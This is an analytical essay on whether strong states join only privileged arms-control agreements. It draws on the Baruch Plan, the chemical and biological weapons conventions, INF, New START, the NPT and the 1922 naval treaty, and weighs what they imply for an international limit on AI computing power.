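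The realist can also argue that coercion is cheaper than payment. If the strong state can threaten to cut off trade worth 2 to each weak state, a weak state loses 2 by refusing and only 1 by complying, so it complies without being paid. The strong state keeps its 20, minus what it spends on policing unwilling states. Coercion is better for it than paying as long as policing costs less than 1.5 per weak state. At 2 per state, the regime isn't worth having for the strong state. Hurd's claim that coercion gets more expensive with use implies that this cost will rise.

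An outside option has a similar effect on the strong state's gains. If a rival organisation offers each weak state a deal worth 1, the strong state must pay each of them 2 to match it, which uses up its entire gain from the exemption. The equal limit survives the same offer because it already gives each weak state 2.

The weak states could also pay the strong state to accept the equal limit. If the limit were worth 45 to the strong state, it would fall 5 short of joining. The weak states could make up the difference by paying 0.5 each, and each would still be 1.5 ahead. To outbid the paid exemption, they would have to pay a little over 1 each, which would still leave them better off than under the exemption. If the limit were worth only 30 to the strong state, they would have to give up their entire gain just for it to break even. Advocates of equal limits therefore need the leader to put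 a fairly high value on its rival's restraint, but that value needn't be high enough for the leader to join without payment.

Realists and their critics could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the numbers that go into it. Critics of privilege expect unequal regimes to become expensive to police and to prompt rival organisations, which can be checked against the historical record. The two sides also disagree about whether an equal limit is worth 60 to the leader, which depends on whether the rival would keep to it. If a secret breach by the rival would cut that value to 30, the leader should join only if it thinks the chance of a breach is below one in three. It should prefer the equal limit to the paid exemption only if it thinks the chance is below one in six.

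## Whether strong states join only agreements that exempt them

Governments seldom say in advance how much they would value a limit on their rival, but past negotiations offer some evidence because they show what great powers accepted and what they turned down. Realists claim that great powers join only agreements that privilege them. A treaty that great powers joined on the same terms as everyone else is evidence against this claim, though much weaker evidence if the treaty was shallow. A treaty they refused because it gave them no privilege is evidence for the claim.

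### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. An earlier American report had concluded that inspection alone could not provide security, largely because of national rivalries. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints Baruch's proposal, under which only the authority could do research on atomic explosives and other nuclear work would need its licence. If inspectors found anyone else running a dangerous plant, they would know at once that it was illegal.

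The Baruch Plan would have barred all five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect a state that broke the agreement. Baruch thought that a state that seized one of the international authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate. But the plan would also have given the United States a temporary exemption, allowing it to keep making bombs and to keep its existing ones until the controls were working and states had agreed on punishments.

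Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counter-proposal. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The terms applied to every state, but only the United States had stocks to destroy. The Soviet government wanted the United States to disarm before any form of the authority existed and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), knew that the Americans would refuse. Both plans would have ended with no state owning a bomb, but they differed over which state had to trust the other first.

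The commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946*, a newspaper report of the vote, describes the veto over punishments as the only major point still in dispute. Gromyko accepted that inspection bodies could decide by majority in appropriate cases, but he said that sanctions without a veto contradicted the Charter. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote a tribute to the proposal's "fairness". According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, some delegates had privately called the veto clause "unrealistic" in June. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

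This looks like good evidence for the realists, since the one great power that would not give up its veto stayed out. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, explains the outcome in roughly this way but adds that the United States would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls.

Evidence from the Soviet side makes the veto look less important. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables, quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. If Gromyko was right, restoring the veto would not have won Soviet agreement to a plan that stopped the Soviet programme. The American offer was also less firm than it looked. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project,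 thought the Soviet Union needed another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, so keeping the monopoly seemed attractive. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that the US administration had given up hope of international control by mid-1946, and that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail.

The disputed clause would not have added much protection. The commission's report noted that a grave violation might give other states the right of self-defence under the Charter, which no veto can block. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore better evidence about outside options than about the veto. The United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union was confident of getting it, so each could do without an agreement that required it to make concessions first.

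### A court and a ban without the great powers

The 1998 Rome Statute set up the International Criminal Court to try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. American negotiators wanted the Security Council to control which cases reached the court, which would have let the United States veto prosecutions of its own soldiers. The conference instead let cases go ahead without the Council's approval. The Council can suspend a case for a year, but only by passing a resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

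The 1998 Rome conference approved the statute of the International Criminal Court by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China among the seven. The United States later signed but announced in 2002 that it would not ratify. Russia also signed but withdrew its signature in 2016. Britain and France joined. France used a clause that let new members exempt themselves from the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, but gave up this exemption early, in 2008.

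The United States later got an exemption without joining the statute. In June 2002 it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia, and within two weeks the Security Council asked the court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers from non-member states for a year. The Council renewed the request once. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not get enough votes for a second renewal and gave up. A state outside the statute could therefore use its veto to protect its soldiers, as long as enough other states were willing to go along.

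The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, has a similar history. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay before the ban took effect and a right to leave the treaty in wartime. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out, as did Russia and China. Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite the treaty as one of several recent agreements that lack major powers, although Britain and France belong to it.

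The mine ban held for a quarter of a century and achieved a good deal without the great powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States, which has never joined, has hardly used such mines since the Gulf War of 1991. But the ban began to lose members where one of the great powers seemed likely to attack. Russia laid mines across much of Ukraine after its invasion in 2022, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention because of the threat from Russia, which the ban did not bind.

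For these two treaties, the choices of three of the five permanent members fit the claim that strong states decide by how much they would have to give up. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons and vetoes, but they accepted the same rules as other members. They may have had less to lose because they fight fewer wars alone, or they may have expected their own courts to handle any case first, as the Rome Statute allows. Either way, how a state fights explains its choice better than its rank does.

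### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has asked for

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is harder for realists to explain. It forbids every party to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to it. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, and both had to destroy all of it under international inspection. The last declared stocks were destroyed by July 2023. Inspectors also routinely visit chemical companies in member states, including the United States.

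No great power has a veto in the organisation that runs these inspections. No state has a right to a permanent seat on its 41-member Executive Council, and Russia lost an election for a seat in November 2023.

The United States did seek a privilege in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed to destroy 98 percent of the American chemical weapons stockpile but keep the rest until every state able to make such weapons had joined. Baruch had set a similar condition in 1946, under which the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until other states had accepted controls. Bush dropped his demand in May 1991, and the treaty went ahead without it. A state's request for an exemption is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to join without one.

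The treaty's most intrusive measure, the challenge inspection, is untested because no party has ever requested one. Any party can demand a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop the visit. When Britain concluded that Russia had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the inspectors to identify the substance but did not ask them to search sites in Russia.

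The 1998 act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives no state such a right, so Congress in effect wrote an exemption for its own country after the negotiators had agreed on equal terms. No state has requested a challenge inspection in the United States, so it is unknown whether a president would use the law, though the law may be one reason none has.

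The limit also required less sacrifice than the tonnage suggests. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty. Armies had learned to protect their troops against gas, and both main owners had nuclear weapons. The treaty made the decision hard to reverse and extended it to Russia, which was a real gain, but it did not require the United States to give up anything it badly wanted.

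The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the Security Council veto over punishment intact. Its members can suspend a violator's rights, but they refer the gravest cases to the Council. After Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN investigation that was assigning blame. The convention's members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let their own inspectors identify those responsible, but the vote did not extend to punishment. This arrangement is close to what Gromyko offered in 1946, when he accepted majority decisions on inspection but insisted on a veto over sanctions.

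Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite the convention as a precedent for limits on the computing power that trains AI. It is a good precedent for routine inspection of private companies, but a much weaker one for surprise inspection of a great power's secret sites, which the treaty allows and nobody has tried.

### Missiles and warheads

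The United States and the Soviet Union accepted even closer inspection from each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The rule was the same for both, although the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side sent inspectors to watch the destruction, made short-notice visits and kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants.

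New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set the same ceilings for both: 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The treaty limited the weapons the two countries cared about most, and it exempted neither.

It helped that missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses. An inspector who counts the warheads on a missile learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces or its economy. But the same data centre may serve a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day, so inspectors who can check how its chips are used might also learn secrets unrelated to the limit on AI.

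The INF Treaty bound the United States and Russia equally but left other states free, including China, which built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. The United States withdrew in 2019, mainly because it accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, but American officials also complained that the treaty restricted the United States and not China.

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as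 long as the United States did.

Trump has also wanted China in any new agreement. China has refused, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads would not constrain China for years, while a freeze at current levels would keep its arsenal smaller. A country trying to catch up in AI would take the same position on an equal cap. The United States and Russia could accept equal limits because their arsenals were already roughly equal.

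Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other. In 1946 one side had a nuclear monopoly, and the talks failed. By 1987 neither had a usable advantage to lose, and they agreed to inspections that American and Soviet officials had resisted for decades. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that parity can partly explain agreements that realists attribute to privilege.

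### Equal terms without verification

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for every party, and all five permanent members of the Security Council eventually joined. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the Council, where a permanent member can veto any investigation of itself.

The United States and Britain gave up almost nothing by accepting the limit on biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had already renounced the weapons in 1969. Emery‑Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who expected them to add a "negligible" deterrent effect beside the hydrogen bomb. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that governments signed an agreement without verification because they did not think cheating would seriously threaten them.

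The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged the programme it banned. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, did not admit until 1992 that the programme had continued.

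The Biological Weapons Convention had equal terms and great-power members, but the Soviet Union violated it for nearly twenty years. A rule that nobody checks in effect exempts any state willing to lie and able to hide its activities. This is worse than an open exemption because the honest parties don't know they have granted it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, saying that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

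### Emery‑Xu and colleagues' treaty survey

Emery‑Xu and colleagues support their case for NPT+ with a list of arms agreements since 1868. They conclude from it that no major power has clearly accepted verified limits on developing a weapon that has no substitute. They also draw the broader conclusion that the list contains no precedent for a regime of verified limits that constrains the major powers.

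The list has 42 entries, which fall into four groups by the verification they record.

| Verification recorded in the list | Agreements |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Each side's own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means | 10 |
| Inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency | 6 |
| Other inspections or missions, actual or planned | 6 |

The 20 agreements without verification include many nineteenth- and early twentieth-century rules on the conduct of war. The nuclear agency's inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. The last group includes a treaty banning all nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined; the Mine Ban Convention; and the 1996 nuclear test ban, which has never entered into force. A chemical agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1990 has never entered into force either. That leaves the INF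 Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

These two agreements are enough to refute the broader conclusion, since both constrained major powers and both had inspections, according to the list. Emery‑Xu and colleagues themselves cite the chemical convention elsewhere as a precedent for international verification.

The list also understates how much inspection great powers have accepted. It gives national technical means as the only form of verification for New START and its predecessor START I, although both provided for on-site inspections. It also credits the biological convention with national technical means, although the article says the convention has no verification provisions. The list leaves out the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Threshold Test Ban of 1974.

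The Threshold Test Ban comes closest to refuting the narrower conclusion too. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It took effect in 1990, after each agreed to let the other measure large explosions on site. It set an equal, verified limit on the development of nuclear weapons, and neither country had a substitute for those weapons. But it constrained them little, because both had already tested much larger bombs, and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for them.

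The INF and chemical cases do not refute the narrower conclusion. Missiles launched from aircraft, ships and submarines could reach many of the same targets as the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, and the treaty let both states keep the warheads. Nuclear and conventional weapons could replace chemical ones. Emery‑Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which limited systems that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States left that treaty in 2002, once the technology looked more promising.

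Realists also explain why small states behave differently. A small state can give up a weapon and rely on a great power's guarantee, but a great power has no stronger state to protect it. This is probably the best reason to think that strong states need special terms, and the record is consistent with it.

However, the claim can be tested on very few weapons. Most have some substitute, so a defender of the claim can usually find one after a great power has signed. Nuclear arms are almost the only weapons that could refute it. The United States and Russia did agree to cap even these in New START, though the 1,550 warheads each kept could do nearly everything that the ones they gave up could have done.

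The prospects for an AI limit therefore depend on how much more a system above the cap could do than one just below it. If the difference is small, a cap resembles New START, and the great powers' record is fairly encouraging. If a little more computing power would bring a decisive advantage, the survey contains no comparable agreement. Uncertainty about the difference also affects timing, since a government that doesn't know what systems above the cap could do may fear that its rival will find out first.

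### Depth, and the treaties nobody proposes

Some scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and inferred that enforcement mattered little. In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that most treaties might require states to change their behavior only slightly. Treaties that require more, they argued, offer bigger gains from cheating and so need stronger punishment.

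Suppose a modest limit is worth 20 a year to each of two states, and a state that cheats gains a one-time extra 20 before the other finds out. The other state can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the agreement for a little over a year. If a much deeper limit is worth 100 a year to each state, but cheating brings a one-time gain of 500, the threatened suspension must last more than five years.

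Perfect compliance with a shallow treaty is poor evidence that great powers will accept equal terms elsewhere. Breaches of more demanding treaties are more informative. The biological convention required a major concession from a Soviet government that wanted germ weapons, but it provided no punishment for violations. The INF Treaty gave both states a way to detect cheating but little recourse except to leave.

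The record is also misleading because diplomats try not to propose treaties that they expect a great power to reject. Suppose there are 100 possible equal limits, and a great power would accept 20 of them because it would give up little by doing so. If diplomats propose those 20 and only five of the others, it accepts 20 out of 25. It would appear to accept 80 percent of equal limits, when it would accept only 20 percent of all the possible ones.

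That bias makes great powers look more willing than they are. The opposite bias arises when small states concede a privilege without finding out whether it was necessary. The great powers then join on unequal terms, and a realist will count the treaty as evidence that those terms were needed. Nobody can observe whether the great powers would have joined on equal terms.

Drafting histories are therefore better evidence than final texts, because they show what a state first demanded and what it later accepted. Examples include Bush's retreat on chemical weapons and Stalin's in 1945 over the veto on discussion. Refusals, such as the American one over landmines, are equally important evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue about the Baruch Plan that a single episode could easily have ended differently, so its outcome alone proves little. They recommend studying the decisions along the way.

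### Which privileges great powers have needed

The table sets out the cases by the terms the great powers faced and what those terms would have cost them.

| Agreement | Terms for the great powers | Permanent members that joined | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No veto over punishment; US keeps bombs at first | None; never adopted | Very high for the US and the Soviet Union |
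| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Equal ban, no inspection | All five | Low, except for the Soviet Union, which cheated |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Equal ban on two states, inspection | Both states concerned | Moderate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Equal ban, inspection | All five | Low to moderate |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Equal ban | Britain, France | Higher for the US, Russia and China |
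| Rome Statute, 1998 | Equal jurisdiction | Britain, France | Depends on how often a state fights |
| New START, 2010 | Equal ceilings on two states, inspection | Both states concerned | Moderate |

Great powers clearly do not generally require a permanent exemption to join an agreement. They have accepted the same bans, ceilings and routine inspections as other states when this required a small or moderate sacrifice. The Baruch Plan is the only case that required a very large sacrifice, and both of the states that mattered wanted to keep or build nuclear weapons. No great power has ever joined a treaty that required it to give up a weapon it regarded as decisive. The realists are right so far on that narrow point, and the NPT's exemption for the five nuclear-armed states fits the pattern.

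Leading states have also asked for temporary exemptions that let them keep their advantage until others have complied. The United States wanted one for atomic bombs and one for chemical weapons, and dropped the demand only for chemical weapons, which it valued less. An AI treaty could allow such an exemption by lowering the leaders' limits in stages as inspectors confirm that others are complying. But as the Soviet reaction in 1946 shows, the state that is behind has to trust the leader to complete its reductions.

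Strong states seem willing to join agreements without formal control over daily decisions. Even Stalin's government accepted majority rule for inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has worked for decades without a veto of its own. But none of these agreements lets other states order sanctions or force against a permanent member over its veto. The Rome Statute, under which Britain and France allow an outside court to try their citizens, is a partial exception. A treaty limiting AI may not need an explicit veto over punishment, since any treaty that sends its worst cases to the Security Council will include one.

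A right to withdraw gives a strong state much of what an exemption would. The INF Treaty, New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention all let a party leave after a few months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The clause is the same for everyone, but a strong state can use it at less risk than a weak one because it has less to fear from how the others respond. A great power that can leave easily has less need of an exemption, but its signature is also worth less to the other parties.

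## Whether unequal agreements lose support over time

The NPT lets any party leave on three months' notice, as New START did. Only North Korea has left since the NPT took effect in 1970. This is some evidence against the claim by critics of privilege that unequal rules lose the support of the states they bind.

### What each side promised

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other parties agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for promises from the five nuclear-weapon states. Article IV recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy and commits the states that have the technology to help others develop it. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

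Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline or numerical targets for disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament talks as well as hold them, but it gave no date.

Many governments disliked these terms from the start. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that critics called the treaty unfair and discriminatory and thought it offered them too little security in exchange. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed."

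France and China, two of the five states the NPT privileges, did not want the treaty at first and joined only in 1992. Their exemption was therefore not enough to bring them in, and the regime lasted its first 22 years without them. China's absence did harm the regime, since China helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the early 1980s, when it had made no promise under the NPT to refrain.

### How well the bargain has held

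The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That count still includes North Korea because the other parties have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

The number of nuclear-armed states is better evidence than the number of treaty members. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, although more than 30 have explored the option. The first five got it within 19 years of one another. In the six decades since, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have followed, though South Africa later gave up its bombs. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think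 tank, adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea came close by separating plutonium while it was a member.

The parties also had a chance to let the treaty lapse. The original text ran for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Several non-aligned states preferred fixed periods, which would have let them make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, and the states without nuclear weapons thus gave up their best bargaining position. In exchange, the nuclear-weapon states accepted promises that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

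None of this shows that the treaty caused the restraint. Most countries may have joined because they had no interest in the bomb, so simply comparing members with non-members can badly mislead. Suppose that 90 of 100 states never want the bomb and that each of the other ten has a 20% chance of pursuing it in any year, whether or not it joins. All 90 join the treaty, and so do five of the ten. On average, about 1% of members will then pursue the bomb each year, compared with 20% of non-members, even though the treaty has no effect.

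Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this distortion in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then paired members with non-members that had similar estimates. The estimated yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, another CSIS article, calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. Of the 13 statistical studies it counts, six found that members were less likely to seek the bomb, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

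Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, however, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. But few states have built the bomb, and historians still disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a handful of cases can change the results of such studies.

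The study also compares members with non-members, so it can't show whether a treaty with equal terms would have done better, or whether support for this one is falling. Realists and their critics disagree about these broader questions.

### Signs of wear

India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, are the only UN members that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, apart from South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. In 2008 the group of countries that controls nuclear exports agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, which was part of what members were promised, although India had not given up its nuclear weapons.

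North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has faced heavy sanctions as a result, but no state has attacked it. Iran was still a party in May 2026, and by then the United States and Israel had attacked its inspected nuclear facilities. The cases differ in other ways, such as North Korea's ability to bombard Seoul with ordinary artillery. Still, a government comparing them could reasonably conclude that membership offers little protection.

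The most common evidence of declining support is the record of the review conferences. The parties hold these conferences about every five years and make decisions by consensus.

| Conference | Agreed review? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | |
| 1990 | No | Test ban |
| 1995 | No, but extended the treaty | Disarmament |
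| 2000 | Yes | |
| 2005 | No | Agenda, earlier disarmament promises, Iran, Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | |
| 2015 | No | Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three NPT review conferences in a row had never failed before. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 broke down over the nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament, as critics of privilege would expect, but the parties still made the treaty permanent in 1995. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the three recent failures to regional conflicts instead.

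Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and that Russia objected in 2022. In 2026 the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision. A privileged state was on one side of all three disputes, while the states that resent the exemption most were willing to accept a text that gave them very little.

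The five nuclear-weapon states conceded little in the 2026 negotiations. According to Flatoff and Kimball, they quarrelled about arsenals and testing but worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. It shrank from 13 pages to eight. Negotiators removed or weakened several passages, according to the UN account, including criticism of the expansion of arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply a right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Supporters of the test ban kept their language in the draft. Six countries, including Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states.

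Every obligation in the treaty remains in force after a failed conference. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their promises if they did not keep their own.

### The treaty to ban the bomb

States that lost patience with Article VI have also written their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, possess or threaten to use such weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. The treaty took effect in 2021, and by late 2025 it had 74 parties, among them Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Indonesia.

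No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons for all states, and neither has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The allies without nuclear weapons rely on American ones for protection, so they benefit from the great-power exemption that other states resent. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iran voted for the treaty in 2017 but had not signed it by late 2025.

The ban treaty is fairly weak evidence that the NPT is breaking down. Its parties have all stayed in the NPT, and its preamble calls the NPT a cornerstone of disarmament. Most of them have never tried to build a bomb and would be unlikely to do so if the NPT vanished. The ban treaty does show that resentment is real and organised, but it also gives countries a way to express that resentment without leaving the NPT, which may even make the NPT more stable.

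### Rival explanations for the regime's survival

One explanation is that states stay because they get enough out of the bargain. If the disarmament promise were central to this, slow disarmament should have driven members away. The disarmament record is mixed. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives an estimate of 12,241 for January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. But the European Leadership Network (2024) observes that all the nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals to keep them in service for decades. Scheinman (2021) describes a long dispute among the parties over whether cuts or modernisation affect other states' decisions about the bomb at all. So far no state has left because disarmament was too slow, which suggests that the effect is small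 or indirect, for example by making states less willing to accept tighter inspections.

The neighbours' restraint is probably the more valuable part of the bargain. A country that would like the bomb may still prefer a region where nobody has it. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the United States disarms.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that this benefit explains why most members comply, but not all. In their model, most states comply voluntarily because they prefer the regime to a world full of nuclear powers. A few want nuclear weapons anyway, and the United States and the Soviet Union had to coerce them. Neither superpower would have done this alone, because the other would have gained by letting it carry the burden. Both had also learned from France and China that allies disobey once they have nuclear weapons.

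The superpowers bribed and threatened some of their clients into signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1970s American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) collects several historians' reactions to the argument. Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was the superpowers' main motive for colluding. He thinks they did so because each could now destroy the other and they needed to stabilise Europe, where the Soviet government worried chiefly about West Germany. Under either account, the regime depends on great-power pressure.

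That pressure was uneven. Pakistan kept its programme in the 1980s because the United States needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the programme but that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

Security guarantees explain why a different group of states went without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs and had powerful enemies, but the United States promised to defend them. Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum, wonders how much of their restraint came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed there. Either way, these countries received compensation that the NPT itself does not provide.

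The last explanation is that most countries had no use for the bomb. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister who said it would be stupid to build one because "We have no threats." But Brazil's navy began a secret uranium enrichment programme at about that time. Brazil and Argentina had both refused to join the NPT. After their military governments fell, they opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty was as unequal as it had been when Argentina denounced it, but the two countries no longer feared each other.

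These explanations mostly cover different countries, so they don't really conflict. In all of them, the inequality itself seems to have had little influence on who built the bomb. This supports the realist case, but the regime Coe and Vaynman describe is sustainable only while few states need coercing.

Suppose a regime gives the two superpowers a combined benefit of 30 units a year, and holding back one unwilling state uses up 5 of them. The superpowers will hold back up to six such states. If rivalry then leads each superpower to shield its own friends, so that holding back one state uses up 10 units, they will hold back only three, and the regime will fail if there are five. Until then, the membership would have looked the same with one unwilling state as with five, so a long, quiet record is weaker evidence of future stability than it seems.

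There are signs that support for the nuclear nonproliferation regime is getting harder to secure. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that the regime depended on cooperation among the great powers and that competition between them is now weakening it. Bell and colleagues (2023) think every factor behind past American success is declining, so the United States will have to "pay more" for each deal. Failures may also lead to more failures. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations to test whether the regime's track record affects how well its members comply, and found strong evidence that it does.

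### A treaty whose slighted party could leave

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleship tonnage by a fixed ratio. For every five tons allowed to the United States and to Britain, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. This inequality was among the great powers, rather than between them and other states.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total, not 60. Its naval planners believed an attacking fleet had to be 50 percent stronger than the defender's. At 70 percent, an American fleet would have an advantage of 1.43 to 1, so its attack should fail. At 60 percent, the advantage would be 1.67 to 1 and the attack might succeed. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

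Japan was also much better off with the treaty than without it. Its navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and the American economy was many times larger. In an open race, the United States could have built far more than five ships for every three of Japan's.

The ratio nevertheless became a grievance in Japanese politics. In 1930 the government accepted limits on smaller ships at a conference in London, on somewhat better terms, and the naval staff and nationalist parties accused it of betraying the country's defence. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, that November, and he died of the wound the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it walked out of the next naval conference. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936,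 and in 1937 Japan began building the largest battleships in the world.

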